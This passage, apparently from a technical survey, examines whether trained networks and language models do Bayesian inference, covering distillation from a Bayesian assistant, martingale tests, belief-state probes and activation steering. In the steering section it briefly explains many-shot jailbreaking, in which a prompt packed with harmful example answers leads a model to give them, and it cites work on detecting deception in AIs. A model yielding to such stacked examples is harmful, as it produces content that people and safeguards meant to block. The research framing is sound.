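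With so few possibilities, a short program called the Bayesian Assistant can compute the exact posterior. It starts with a uniform prior and, after five rounds, recommends the right flight 81% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best of eight language models without special training reached 58%, and human participants reached 47% on a sample of the users.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on 6,240 dialogues, ten for each user. One version of each model learned to copy the user's true choices, and another learned to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows the final accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned only on flights. The last column shows the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy for flights and hotels, but for shopping it shows the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on shopping.

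| Task | No fine-tuning | Copying true choices | Copying the Assistant | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

The shopping result matters most for the method, because a Bayesian program for real products with long descriptions would be hard to write. The ranking was the same on every task for the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three are small models from 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

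Copying a teacher who is often wrong surprisingly works better than copying the right answers. A large enough network trained on enough true choices would also learn the posterior predictive, by the log-loss derivation. But early in a dialogue, the true choice depends on preferences the model cannot yet know, so two users with identical histories may choose differently. The Assistant always gives the same answer to the same history, which should make the pattern easier to learn. Too little data may not fully explain the difference, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement with more dialogues. They did rule out that mistakes help in themselves, since accuracy fell to 45% when they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong ones.

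The teacher's prior also affected the result. Gemma reached 76% with a teacher whose uniform prior matched the simulated users, 71% with one whose prior matched Gemma's stated expectations, and 66% with one whose prior was the opposite of those expectations.

With 500 human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, the fine-tuned models did better than the Assistant they had learned from. The Assistant's likelihood assumes users always pick the flight they like best, so one careless choice can reduce the probability of their true preferences to zero.

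Agreement with a Bayesian program doesn't show that a network carries out the same inference internally. Two papers have directly studied whether networks do: *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding the prior in a trained network

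A trained network gets its prior from the simulator rather than from an explicit specification, as in a hand-written program. To change this prior, an engineer has to alter the simulator, for example by making slippery floors rarer, and retrain the network.

Even someone who reads the simulator's code may misjudge the prior. Suppose a programmer sets each coin's bias to the average of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. This treats heads and tails alike, but almost all the biases will lie between 0.3 and 0.7. After 7 heads in ten tosses, the best prediction is about 0.55 instead of 0.67. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in estimating an average when some values are missing. A prior can imply that the missing values almost certainly resemble the observed ones. If they differ a lot, the estimate approaches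 the truth only slowly as data accumulate.

Testing the finished network can reveal part of its prior. Before the first toss, a network trained on uniform biases and one trained on averaged biases both predict 0.5, as would a network trained only on two-headed and two-tailed coins. After one head, the three predictions are 0.67, 0.52 and 1, respectively. But a network that reads tables with thousands of columns has too many possible inputs to test them all.

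Researchers can also ask a language model about its expectations. When Qiu and colleagues asked about travellers in general, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers favoured cheap, short and early flights, while Gemma's mostly indicated no preference except for fewer stops. The researchers warn that Gemma's stated expectations may differ from the ones it uses to make recommendations.

Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise without developers intending it, when a network with limited memory learns from one long stream of data. The memory keeps returning to the same state, which divides the stream into segments that act like separate tasks. The data then determine the prior, and developers can't easily control what the network learns to do.

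## What it means for a machine to be Bayesian

A network trained to predict coin tosses can give almost the same probabilities as an exact Bayesian program, although no line of its code applies Bayes' theorem. People who call such a network Bayesian may mean any of three things:

- *Matching*: the machine's outputs are the ones that a Bayesian model prescribes for the same inputs.
- *Interpretation*: an observer can also read the machine's internal states as beliefs that change as Bayes' theorem requires.
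- *Implementation*: those states also cause the outputs in the way the model describes. The prior and the evidence produce a posterior, and the posterior and the utilities produce an action.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it and needs more evidence.

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction using the levels of analysis proposed by the vision researcher David Marr: what a system does and why, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, apply these levels to sorting bars into two categories. The lengths in each category follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on 10 cm in one category and 12 cm in the other. If both categories are equally common, assigning every bar longer than 11 cm to the category with the longer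 average makes the fewest mistakes.

A program that calculates both posteriors follows this rule, and so does a program that only compares each bar with 11 cm. If the longer bars became rarer, the second program would have the same problem as the delivery robot with the two-line rule, because it has no prior to change.

### When a state can be read as a belief

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines exactly what it means to interpret a machine as Bayesian. It treats a machine as a set of internal states with a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation requires a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis, and a map from each internal state to a probability distribution over the hypotheses.

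Let b(h | m) be the belief in hypothesis h that the map assigns to state m. If input z can take the machine from m to m′, a consistent reading must satisfy

b(h | m) × P(z | h) = P(z | m) × b(h | m′)

for every h, where P(z | m) is the sum of b(h | m) × P(z | h) over all hypotheses. This is Bayes' theorem, with the old state standing for the prior and the new state for the posterior. A more general version covers hidden states that change over time, as in a Bayes filter.

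One of their examples is a machine that counts coin tosses. Its state is a pair of numbers (i, j), which can start at (1, 1). Heads adds 1 to i and tails adds 1 to j. On one reading, the machine is estimating the coin's chance of heads, h, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The state (i, j) then stands for a belief with a density proportional to

hⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − h)ʲ⁻¹.

After 7 heads and 3 tails, the belief state is (8, 4), which gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, on the next toss.

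On another reading, the machine is deciding between only two possible coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds of the heads-biased coin and each tail divides them by three, so only the difference k = i − j matters:

P(heads-biased coin | k) = 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

In state (8, 4), k is 4, so this reading gives a belief of 0.988 in the heads-biased coin and a probability of 0.74 for heads on the next toss. After 104 heads and 100 tails, k is again 4 and the probability is still 0.74, while the other reading now gives 0.51. Both readings satisfy the condition exactly in every state, and the machine does the same counting under both.

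Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, though they leave open whether the designer's intentions could. The condition doesn't involve the outside world, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent but wrong. An observer could still interpret the counter as reasoning consistently about one coin even if the tosses came from two alternating coins.

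The condition rules out some interpretations of a machine's states as beliefs. Suppose a machine remembers only the last toss of a coin. After a head, another head leaves it in the same state, so its belief about the coin can't have changed. An observer could interpret that state as certainty that the coin has two heads, since the condition places no limits on how a machine responds to an input its belief rules out. But if both outcomes are possible under the belief in each state, the two states must stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues also show that if every input could take a finite machine from any state to any other, all its states must stand for the same belief.

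However, a machine can satisfy the condition without doing any inference. If it only records every input, an observer can choose any prior and model, calculate the posterior that follows from each recording, and assign it to that recording.

### Five test cases

The three claims give different answers for different systems.

| System | Matching | Interpretation | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
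| Lectern | Yes, trivially | Only trivially | No |
| Pea roots | For one pattern of growth | Not shown | No evidence |
| Look-up table | Yes, for the inputs it covers | Yes, if it records its inputs | No |
| Policy trained by reward | Roughly, on familiar tasks | Possible | Needs testing |
| Robot with a stored belief | Depends on its approximations | Yes, if it updates correctly | Yes for the belief, but not always for the action |

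The lectern example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Rescorla's version, someone explains why a lectern doesn't move by claiming that it wants to be in the best place in the universe and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the law of inertia explains the same fact without beliefs and also predicts what happens when someone pushes the lectern.

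Pea roots are a harder case. Rescorla describes a 2016 experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level was constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low.

Expected utility can account for this pattern. Suppose a plant needs 5 units to survive. If the average is 8, a constant pot always provides enough, while a pot that provides either 2 or 14 does so only half the time. If the average is 3, a constant pot never provides enough, while a pot that provides either 0 or 6 provides enough half the time. But a plant has no nervous system, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it calculates expected utilities. The roots respond to real variation in the soil, and they don't need credences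 about it to do so.

A look-up table can match a Bayesian model perfectly if it lists the right response to every sequence of readings. Covering 20 readings with two possible values each would take about a million entries. The table's record of past readings also meets the consistency condition. But no part of the table plays the role of the prior, so changing the prior means rewriting the entries.

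Training a policy by reward doesn't determine what it has learned. Rescorla accepts that such training can produce a system that mimics some kinds of approximate Bayesian inference. The system's memory might track the posterior, or the system might use shortcuts that work only on familiar tasks.

A robot with a Kalman filter stores its belief explicitly and uses it to calculate the next one, but it may not choose actions as the Bayesian model prescribes. For example, a robot that uses QMDP has a real belief state but acts as if all its uncertainty will disappear after one step. A variable's name isn't good evidence that a machine is Bayesian, since a programmer can call any grid of scores a "belief".

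### Realism and the argument from altered priors

Philosophers have mostly argued about these claims in relation to human minds. Rescorla, a realist, argues that a Bayesian model's success in explaining behaviour is a reason to believe in its priors and posteriors, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles. The philosopher Ned Block takes the instrumentalist side and argues that evolution favours behaviour that fits Bayesian norms, however an organism produces it. He uses the pea plants as an example. Rescorla replies that nobody has specified a prior or a likelihood for root growth, let alone used them to make accurate numerical predictions. Bayesian models of perception do make such predictions, and a single model can explain several illusions.

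Rescorla's *argument from altered priors* relies on the fact that people's responses change quickly when the statistics of their surroundings change. In a 2011 virtual reality experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, people estimated how far they had moved. Their estimates shifted towards the average of the distances they had encountered, although they received no feedback after a few practice trials. A realist can explain this by saying that their prior changed to match the distances. If the brain only behaves as if it had a prior, there is no obvious reason for its responses to change in this way.

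Block answers that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing that prior. Rescorla accepts this possibility but wants to see a specific model that explains the change equally well. Learning from rewards doesn't seem to explain it, because the participants received almost no rewards.

Such a model is easier to provide for machines. A programmer could add the recent average as another input to a look-up table, and the table's responses would shift without any feedback. A network meta-trained on many sessions with different averages could also learn to shift its estimates, and after training it would do so without further rewards or changes to its weights. A realist might reply that the network's memory now contains a prior. That may well be true, but the shift in its outputs can't show it, because the table's outputs shift too. The argument from altered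 priors is therefore weaker for machines than for people.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, criticise realism on different grounds. There are other formal ways to represent uncertainty, such as imprecise probabilities, which are ranges rather than single numbers, and ranking theory, which orders hypotheses by how surprising they would be. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than these alternatives, and that the evidence doesn't clearly favour it. They suspect that researchers often choose it because statistics and machine learning have already supplied the tools. They recommend staying agnostic about whether the mind contains the states that Bayesian models describe.

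Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, think both sides treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a model describes only inputs and outputs or also the mechanism between them. The second is whether the model gives knowledge of the world or is merely a useful tool. A model that describes only inputs and outputs can still be a true explanation, as when biologists explain an animal's life cycle by showing that it is the best of the available life cycles. Similarly, a Bayesian model can explain why the delivery robot's designer installed the two-line rule, even though the robot stores no probabilities.

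### What changes when engineers can open the machine

An engineer can read and change a robot's program, whereas psychologists have to infer a person's prior from behaviour and brain measurements. If a delivery robot stores a prior, the engineer can alter it, leave everything else alone, and check whether the posterior and the route change as the model predicts. This directly tests whether the robot implements the Bayesian model, because it changes a supposed cause and measures its effects. The engineer can also return the robot to exactly the same state and try a different input.

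Reading a machine's code can also show whether it uses probabilities or some other measure, such as the "certainty factors" of the 1995 robot that tracked several possible locations. Colombo and colleagues raise the same question about people.

The program can represent probabilities without listing every one, as Kalman filters and particle filters do. Rescorla describes similar ways the brain might encode credences. The activity of a group of neurons could determine the mean and variance of a bell curve, or the brain could represent a distribution by how often it produces each possible value.

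Trained networks are more difficult because their weights are visible but unlabelled. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a quantity, such as the position of a game piece, from the network's internal activity. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can be unclear whether the information is encoded in the agent, the probe or both. A probe attached to a machine that only records coin tosses could itself learn to calculate the posterior.

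Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by altering the activity and checking whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this could be circular, because assuming that an agent will respond competently to such changes comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world. The warning seems right for a proof that assumes competent responses, but an experiment that measures them still provides evidence, because the network could have failed to respond competently.

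### Different beliefs and goals, same behaviour

Observers who cannot open the machine have to rely on what it does, and even complete information about its choices may not determine its beliefs. The delivery robot's prior for a slippery floor is 0.5. Suppose another robot's prior is 0.2, but it values every outcome on a slippery floor four times as much as the delivery robot does. After observing a shine, the delivery robot's posterior is 0.8 and the other's is 0.5. The delivery robot therefore weights outcomes on slippery and dry floors in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The other robot's ratio is 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, which is also 4 to 1. If there is no shine, the ratio is 1 to 4 for both, so the two robots make the same choices in either case.

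The two robots therefore make the same choice whatever the camera shows. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. If someone could reset both priors to 0.1 without changing the utilities, the robots' choices could differ.

The problem gets worse if the agent might also be bad at pursuing its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π then looks for a pair with

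p(R) = π.

Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit every policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that π prescribes, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action that π prescribes, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

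More observation can't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the whole policy and the environment. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three pairs add very little to that minimum. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer. Like AIXI's prior, this measure depends on the programming language, but only a strange language would reverse the result.

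Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible goal, which behaviour alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time. Someone who sees a dog creep towards unattended food assumes that it wants the food, and can then work out what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that with AI models, researchers are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. One response is to keep all the possibilities open, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does by asking which actions an AI might take in a new situation under any model of the world compatible with its past behaviour.

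### What competence across many goals implies

Behaviour can be much more informative if the observer sets the goals and knows that the agent is good at achieving them. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy contains a *world model*, by which they mean an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
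- the agent always sees the current state and doesn't act at random;
- for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof relies on goals that offer a choice. Suppose lift B comes promptly on 60% of calls, and someone gives the delivery robot this goal: "Either press the red button and then have the lift come promptly on at most 50 of 100 calls, or press the blue button and then have it come promptly on more than 50." A competent robot presses blue, because more than 50 prompt arrivals is more likely. As the threshold rises from 50, an ideal robot switches to red at 60, and this switching point reveals the lift's success rate. Repeating this for every state and action produces a full model of the environment.

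If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.6, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the limit is about 0.07. For a rare event with P = 0.01, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that a rare accident is possible. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts optimally for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them.

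A simpler version of the method was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's, which treats both the goal and the agent's competence as unknown. Richens and colleagues specify the goal and measure competence against the real environment, so only the world model is unknown. Their theorem applies to any competent policy, including an enormous look-up table that lists the right action for every goal, so it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't establish that the agent is Bayesian, because the recovered model is a single set of estimates, with no prior and no record of how certain the agent is.

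The requirement that the agent sees the current state excludes most robots. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this requirement and also allows random choices, as long as δ is below 0.5. The limit matters because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we could infer nothing about the lift from its choices. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

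In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) gets closer to belief states by asking what an agent has to remember. If an agent does well on average at tasks that depend on predicting future observations, its memory must generally differ after histories that call for clearly different predictions. In the corridor with three identical doors, for example, a robot that has just passed another door needs a different memory from one that has passed only wall, provided that some task depends on the difference. This constrains the machine's internal state, but a complete recording of the robot's sensor readings would satisfy the constraint as well as a posterior would.

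All these results depend on the agent being competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent performs poorly on some goals it could reach, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy looks competent. For instance, a delivery robot that keeps taking a short cut down dangerous stairs would be doing well in a building where the stairs were safe. An observer who sees only the robot's choices can't tell whether it misjudges the risk of falling or has an objective that doesn't penalize falls.

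## Tests of Bayesian descriptions on trained networks

Researchers can test a Bayesian description of a trained network by comparing the network's outputs with an exact Bayesian calculation, looking for the posterior in its internal activity, or altering that activity and checking whether the outputs change as the description predicts.

### Comparing a network with the exact answer

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on 14 tasks with known Bayes-optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, and each episode lasted 20 steps. By the end of training, the networks made almost the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal solutions and earned essentially the same rewards. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

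Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks and the Bayesian agents. One machine *simulates* another if each state of the second can be mapped to a state of the first so that the two give the same outputs and still match after every input. The researchers trained an extra network to do this mapping. Mapping the trained network's states to the Bayesian agent's worked well, but the reverse often did not. In a coin task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state but may leave the trained network in two different states, and no mapping can turn one state into two.

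In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks also translated well. An untrained network with a large memory probably ends up in a different state after every history. The translating network then has to compute the posterior itself, as it would from a bare record of coin tosses. A good translation of the states alone is therefore weak evidence that a network does Bayesian inference.

### The martingale test

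Mikulik and colleagues knew the prior because they had designed the tasks. Nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on web text, so a test has to use a property that Bayesian predictors share whatever their prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the *martingale property*. It applies to *exchangeable* data, in which the order makes no difference, as with tosses of a single coin. The prediction for the next toss must equal the prediction for any later one:

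P(toss n+1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n+k is heads | first n tosses).

Take again the coin that landed heads on 7 of its first 10 tosses, where a uniform prior leads to a prediction of 8/12 for toss 11. To predict toss 12 without seeing toss 11, a Bayesian predictor averages over the two ways toss 11 could land. The prediction would rise to 9/13 after heads and fall to 8/13 after tails, so the average is

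8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12.

The average stays the same because an imagined toss contains no new information. Suppose a language model also starts at 0.67 but would move to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Its average prediction for toss 12 is 0.70, although it has received no new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". They give the example of a drug company that stops halfway through a trial of 100 patients and has a language model fill in the other 50 results. If the model lacks the martingale property, the results it fills in could change the estimate of how well the drug works.

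Falck and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue sequences of data, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian program. Given 50 coin tosses, most of the models stayed within the expected range when they added 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left the range more often when they added 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test. Falck and colleagues concluded that *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, is not Bayesian.

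That conclusion depends on the models treating the data as exchangeable. A model trained on all kinds of text might reasonably give some probability to a repeating pattern, or to a coin whose bias changes halfway through. An exact Bayesian predictor with those hypotheses could fail the test too.

A predictor can also pass the test without being Bayesian about the coin. Suppose a program moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 after heads and a fifth of the way towards 0 after tails. If it starts at 0.5, its average estimate after an imagined toss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, as the martingale property requires. But its estimate depends on the order of the tosses, since heads then tails leaves it at 0.48 and tails then heads leaves it at 0.52. The program would fail another of Falck and colleagues' checks, which is based on the fact that a Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about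 the coin should shrink as tosses accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have.

If the program instead moves its estimate a fraction 1/(n + 2) of the way toward the outcome of toss n, its estimates exactly match those of a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) derive a similar equivalence for a bandit task that psychologists give to people. Someone who sees only the choices in such a task can't tell whether a participant applies Bayes' theorem or corrects errors in ever smaller steps.

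### Giving a language model the prior

A researcher can avoid the problem of the unknown prior by stating a prior in the prompt. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with a game in which a language model must identify an invented protein. Each game has eight possible proteins and six noisy experiments, all with made-up names so that the model can't rely on memorised facts. The prompt gives the prior and the probability of each result for each protein, and the model reports its posterior as the results come in.

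Five models played without reasoning before they answered: Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B. All of them strayed far from the correct posterior, and by the end they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. When the Gemma models and Qwen-3.6 could write out intermediate steps first, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian program.

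In a harder version of the game, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the player must estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it made up simulation results or used crude approximations. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These models can clearly do Bayesian calculations. But in the best results, the posterior comes from written-out arithmetic or a program the model runs, so these results don't show that the network's immediate predictions follow Bayes' theorem. The models also gave contradictory answers in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked three of them for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% and the same film scoring at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the answers broke the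 law of probability being tested, for almost every combination of model and law. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. The models seem able to make their answers agree within a chat, but the answers don't come from a single stable set of credences.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked language models' beliefs during games and reports that the changes in log-odds were roughly Bayesian at first, but correlated less with the correct changes as play continued. This happened both with the beliefs that the models stated and with those that the researchers read from the models' internal activity. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that models that became better at inferring a hidden quantity did not reliably become better at predicting what would happen next. A Bayesian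 model calculates its predictions from its beliefs about the hidden quantity, so better inference should lead to better predictions.

### Finding a belief state inside a network

If a network tracks a posterior, its internal activity should contain one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for one in a small transformer trained to predict the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

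The network sees only the letters. An ideal predictor would run a Bayes filter on them:

| Letters so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that the positions matter because sequences that lead to nearby points must lead to similar predictions about the future.

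Shai and colleagues recorded the network's *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They trained a linear probe, which estimates each belief as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The estimates reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so it was not just a product of the network's design. It still appeared when the researchers trained the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

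A network could perhaps do this by storing only its prediction for the next letter. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once the position in the cycle is known, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit is still needed to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

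The network represented these belief states separately. Distances between the exact belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between the next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. The probe found this pattern only when it used data from all the layers. The last layer alone did not contain it, probably because the extra distinctions are no longer needed when the network is about to output a prediction.

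*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims of this kind. It requires that the states identified in a network also predict how the network moves between them on new data, that changing those states has specific effects, and that researchers compare the results with those from an untrained transformer.

### Changing the belief state

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested for this in the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They shifted the network's activity in the direction that a probe associated with a new belief, then compared the network's next-letter probabilities with those the new belief implies.

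| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained on the effects of shifts | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method Shai and colleagues had used, read the beliefs most accurately, but shifts based on it had almost no effect on the network's output. The reason is the way that regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of activity,

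weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activity + penalty).

Ordinary regression doesn't penalize large weights, so it can give a large weight to a direction along which the activity hardly varies. Suppose the activity along one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while the activity along another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the first direction a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. A penalty of 0.01 leaves the first weight at about 0.5 and cuts the second to about 0.1. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance and almost no influence on the output accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Testing the probe on new data did not reveal this problem, because the probe still read the beliefs well.

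Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty whose shifts worked best, which makes that method look somewhat better than it otherwise would. But they chose from only about a dozen probes, each trained only to read beliefs, and the best probe's direction was similar to the one found by the method trained on the effects of shifts.

The ridge probe's success only partly supports the Bayesian description of this network. Emneby and colleagues changed the activity just before the output, which tested whether the prediction depends on the belief, but not whether the network uses one belief to compute the next. In Mess3, the next-letter probabilities also determine the belief, so the activity they changed may simply have been the prediction. The process with the third bit would be a harder test, since many of its belief states share a prediction.

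Emneby and colleagues also tried the methods on Llama-2-7B, using what the model encodes about people's birth years. They replaced the model's activity along one direction for one person with its activity along that direction for another, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. Ordinary regression did no better than leaving the activity unchanged, while ridge regression roughly halved the error.

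### Prompts and steering as changes to one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply a Bayesian model to two common ways of controlling a language model. One is to put examples in the prompt. The other is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. To find this vector, researchers typically subtract the average activity on one set of texts from the average on a contrasting set. Bigelow and colleagues treat both methods as changing the odds that the model gives to a concept, such as a narcissistic character:

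log odds = b + a × m + γ × N¹⁻ᵅ.

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept. The constants a and γ set the size of the effects of steering and of the examples, respectively, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without examples or steering, the concept has a probability of about 0.002. Raising this to 0.5 takes 36 examples. Steering with a × m = 2 reduces the number to 16, and equal steering in the opposite direction increases it to 64. The change can look sudden because log odds that rise steadily produce an S-shaped curve in probability.

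Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples of answers that fit a trait, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the trait to become more likely than not. This could help developers anticipate *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model starts to give them too.

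The formula works for these traits, but that doesn't establish that steering changes a prior. A new prior and an additional piece of evidence would each add a constant to the log odds, so the results fit either explanation. In a strict Bayesian model with independent examples, each example would add the same amount (α = 0), but the fitted formula lets later examples count for less.

Bigelow and colleagues note other limits. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and the pattern does not hold when steering is very strong. Steering usually works in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini-instruct. *Stories in Space* (2026) adds that steering can change beliefs it was not aimed at. For example, steering a model towards sadness also affected its belief about anger.

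### Why small networks give clearer results

Mikulik et al. and Shai et al. found close agreement with a Bayesian model, while Falck et al. and Filbry et al. found large departures from one. The close agreement is partly due to the use of small networks, each trained and tested on the same known process. Under these conditions, minimising log loss leads to the posterior predictive. A language model learns from a huge mixture of texts, of which long lists of coin tosses are presumably a tiny part. The models that Falck et al. tested may have departed from the Bayesian program used for comparison simply because it had a different prior.

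That can't explain why the models in the protein game failed when they answered without reasoning, since the prompt gave them the prior. Too little computation seems a more likely cause, because three of the same models did well once they could write out the steps.

The size of the network may matter less than the data. Emneby and colleagues found that the ordinary probe failed and the ridge probe at least partly succeeded in both a four-layer transformer and Llama-2-7B. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a way to make the data more realistic while the correct belief is still known. A language model wrote ordinary text while the researchers steered it towards different concepts, following a random process they had chosen. Transformers learned the belief states of this hidden process, but these were not the most prominent pattern in their activity. A network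 that predicts real text may have belief states for many hidden variables at once, and finding one of them does not show how much it contributes to the network's behaviour.

### The assistant as an inferred character

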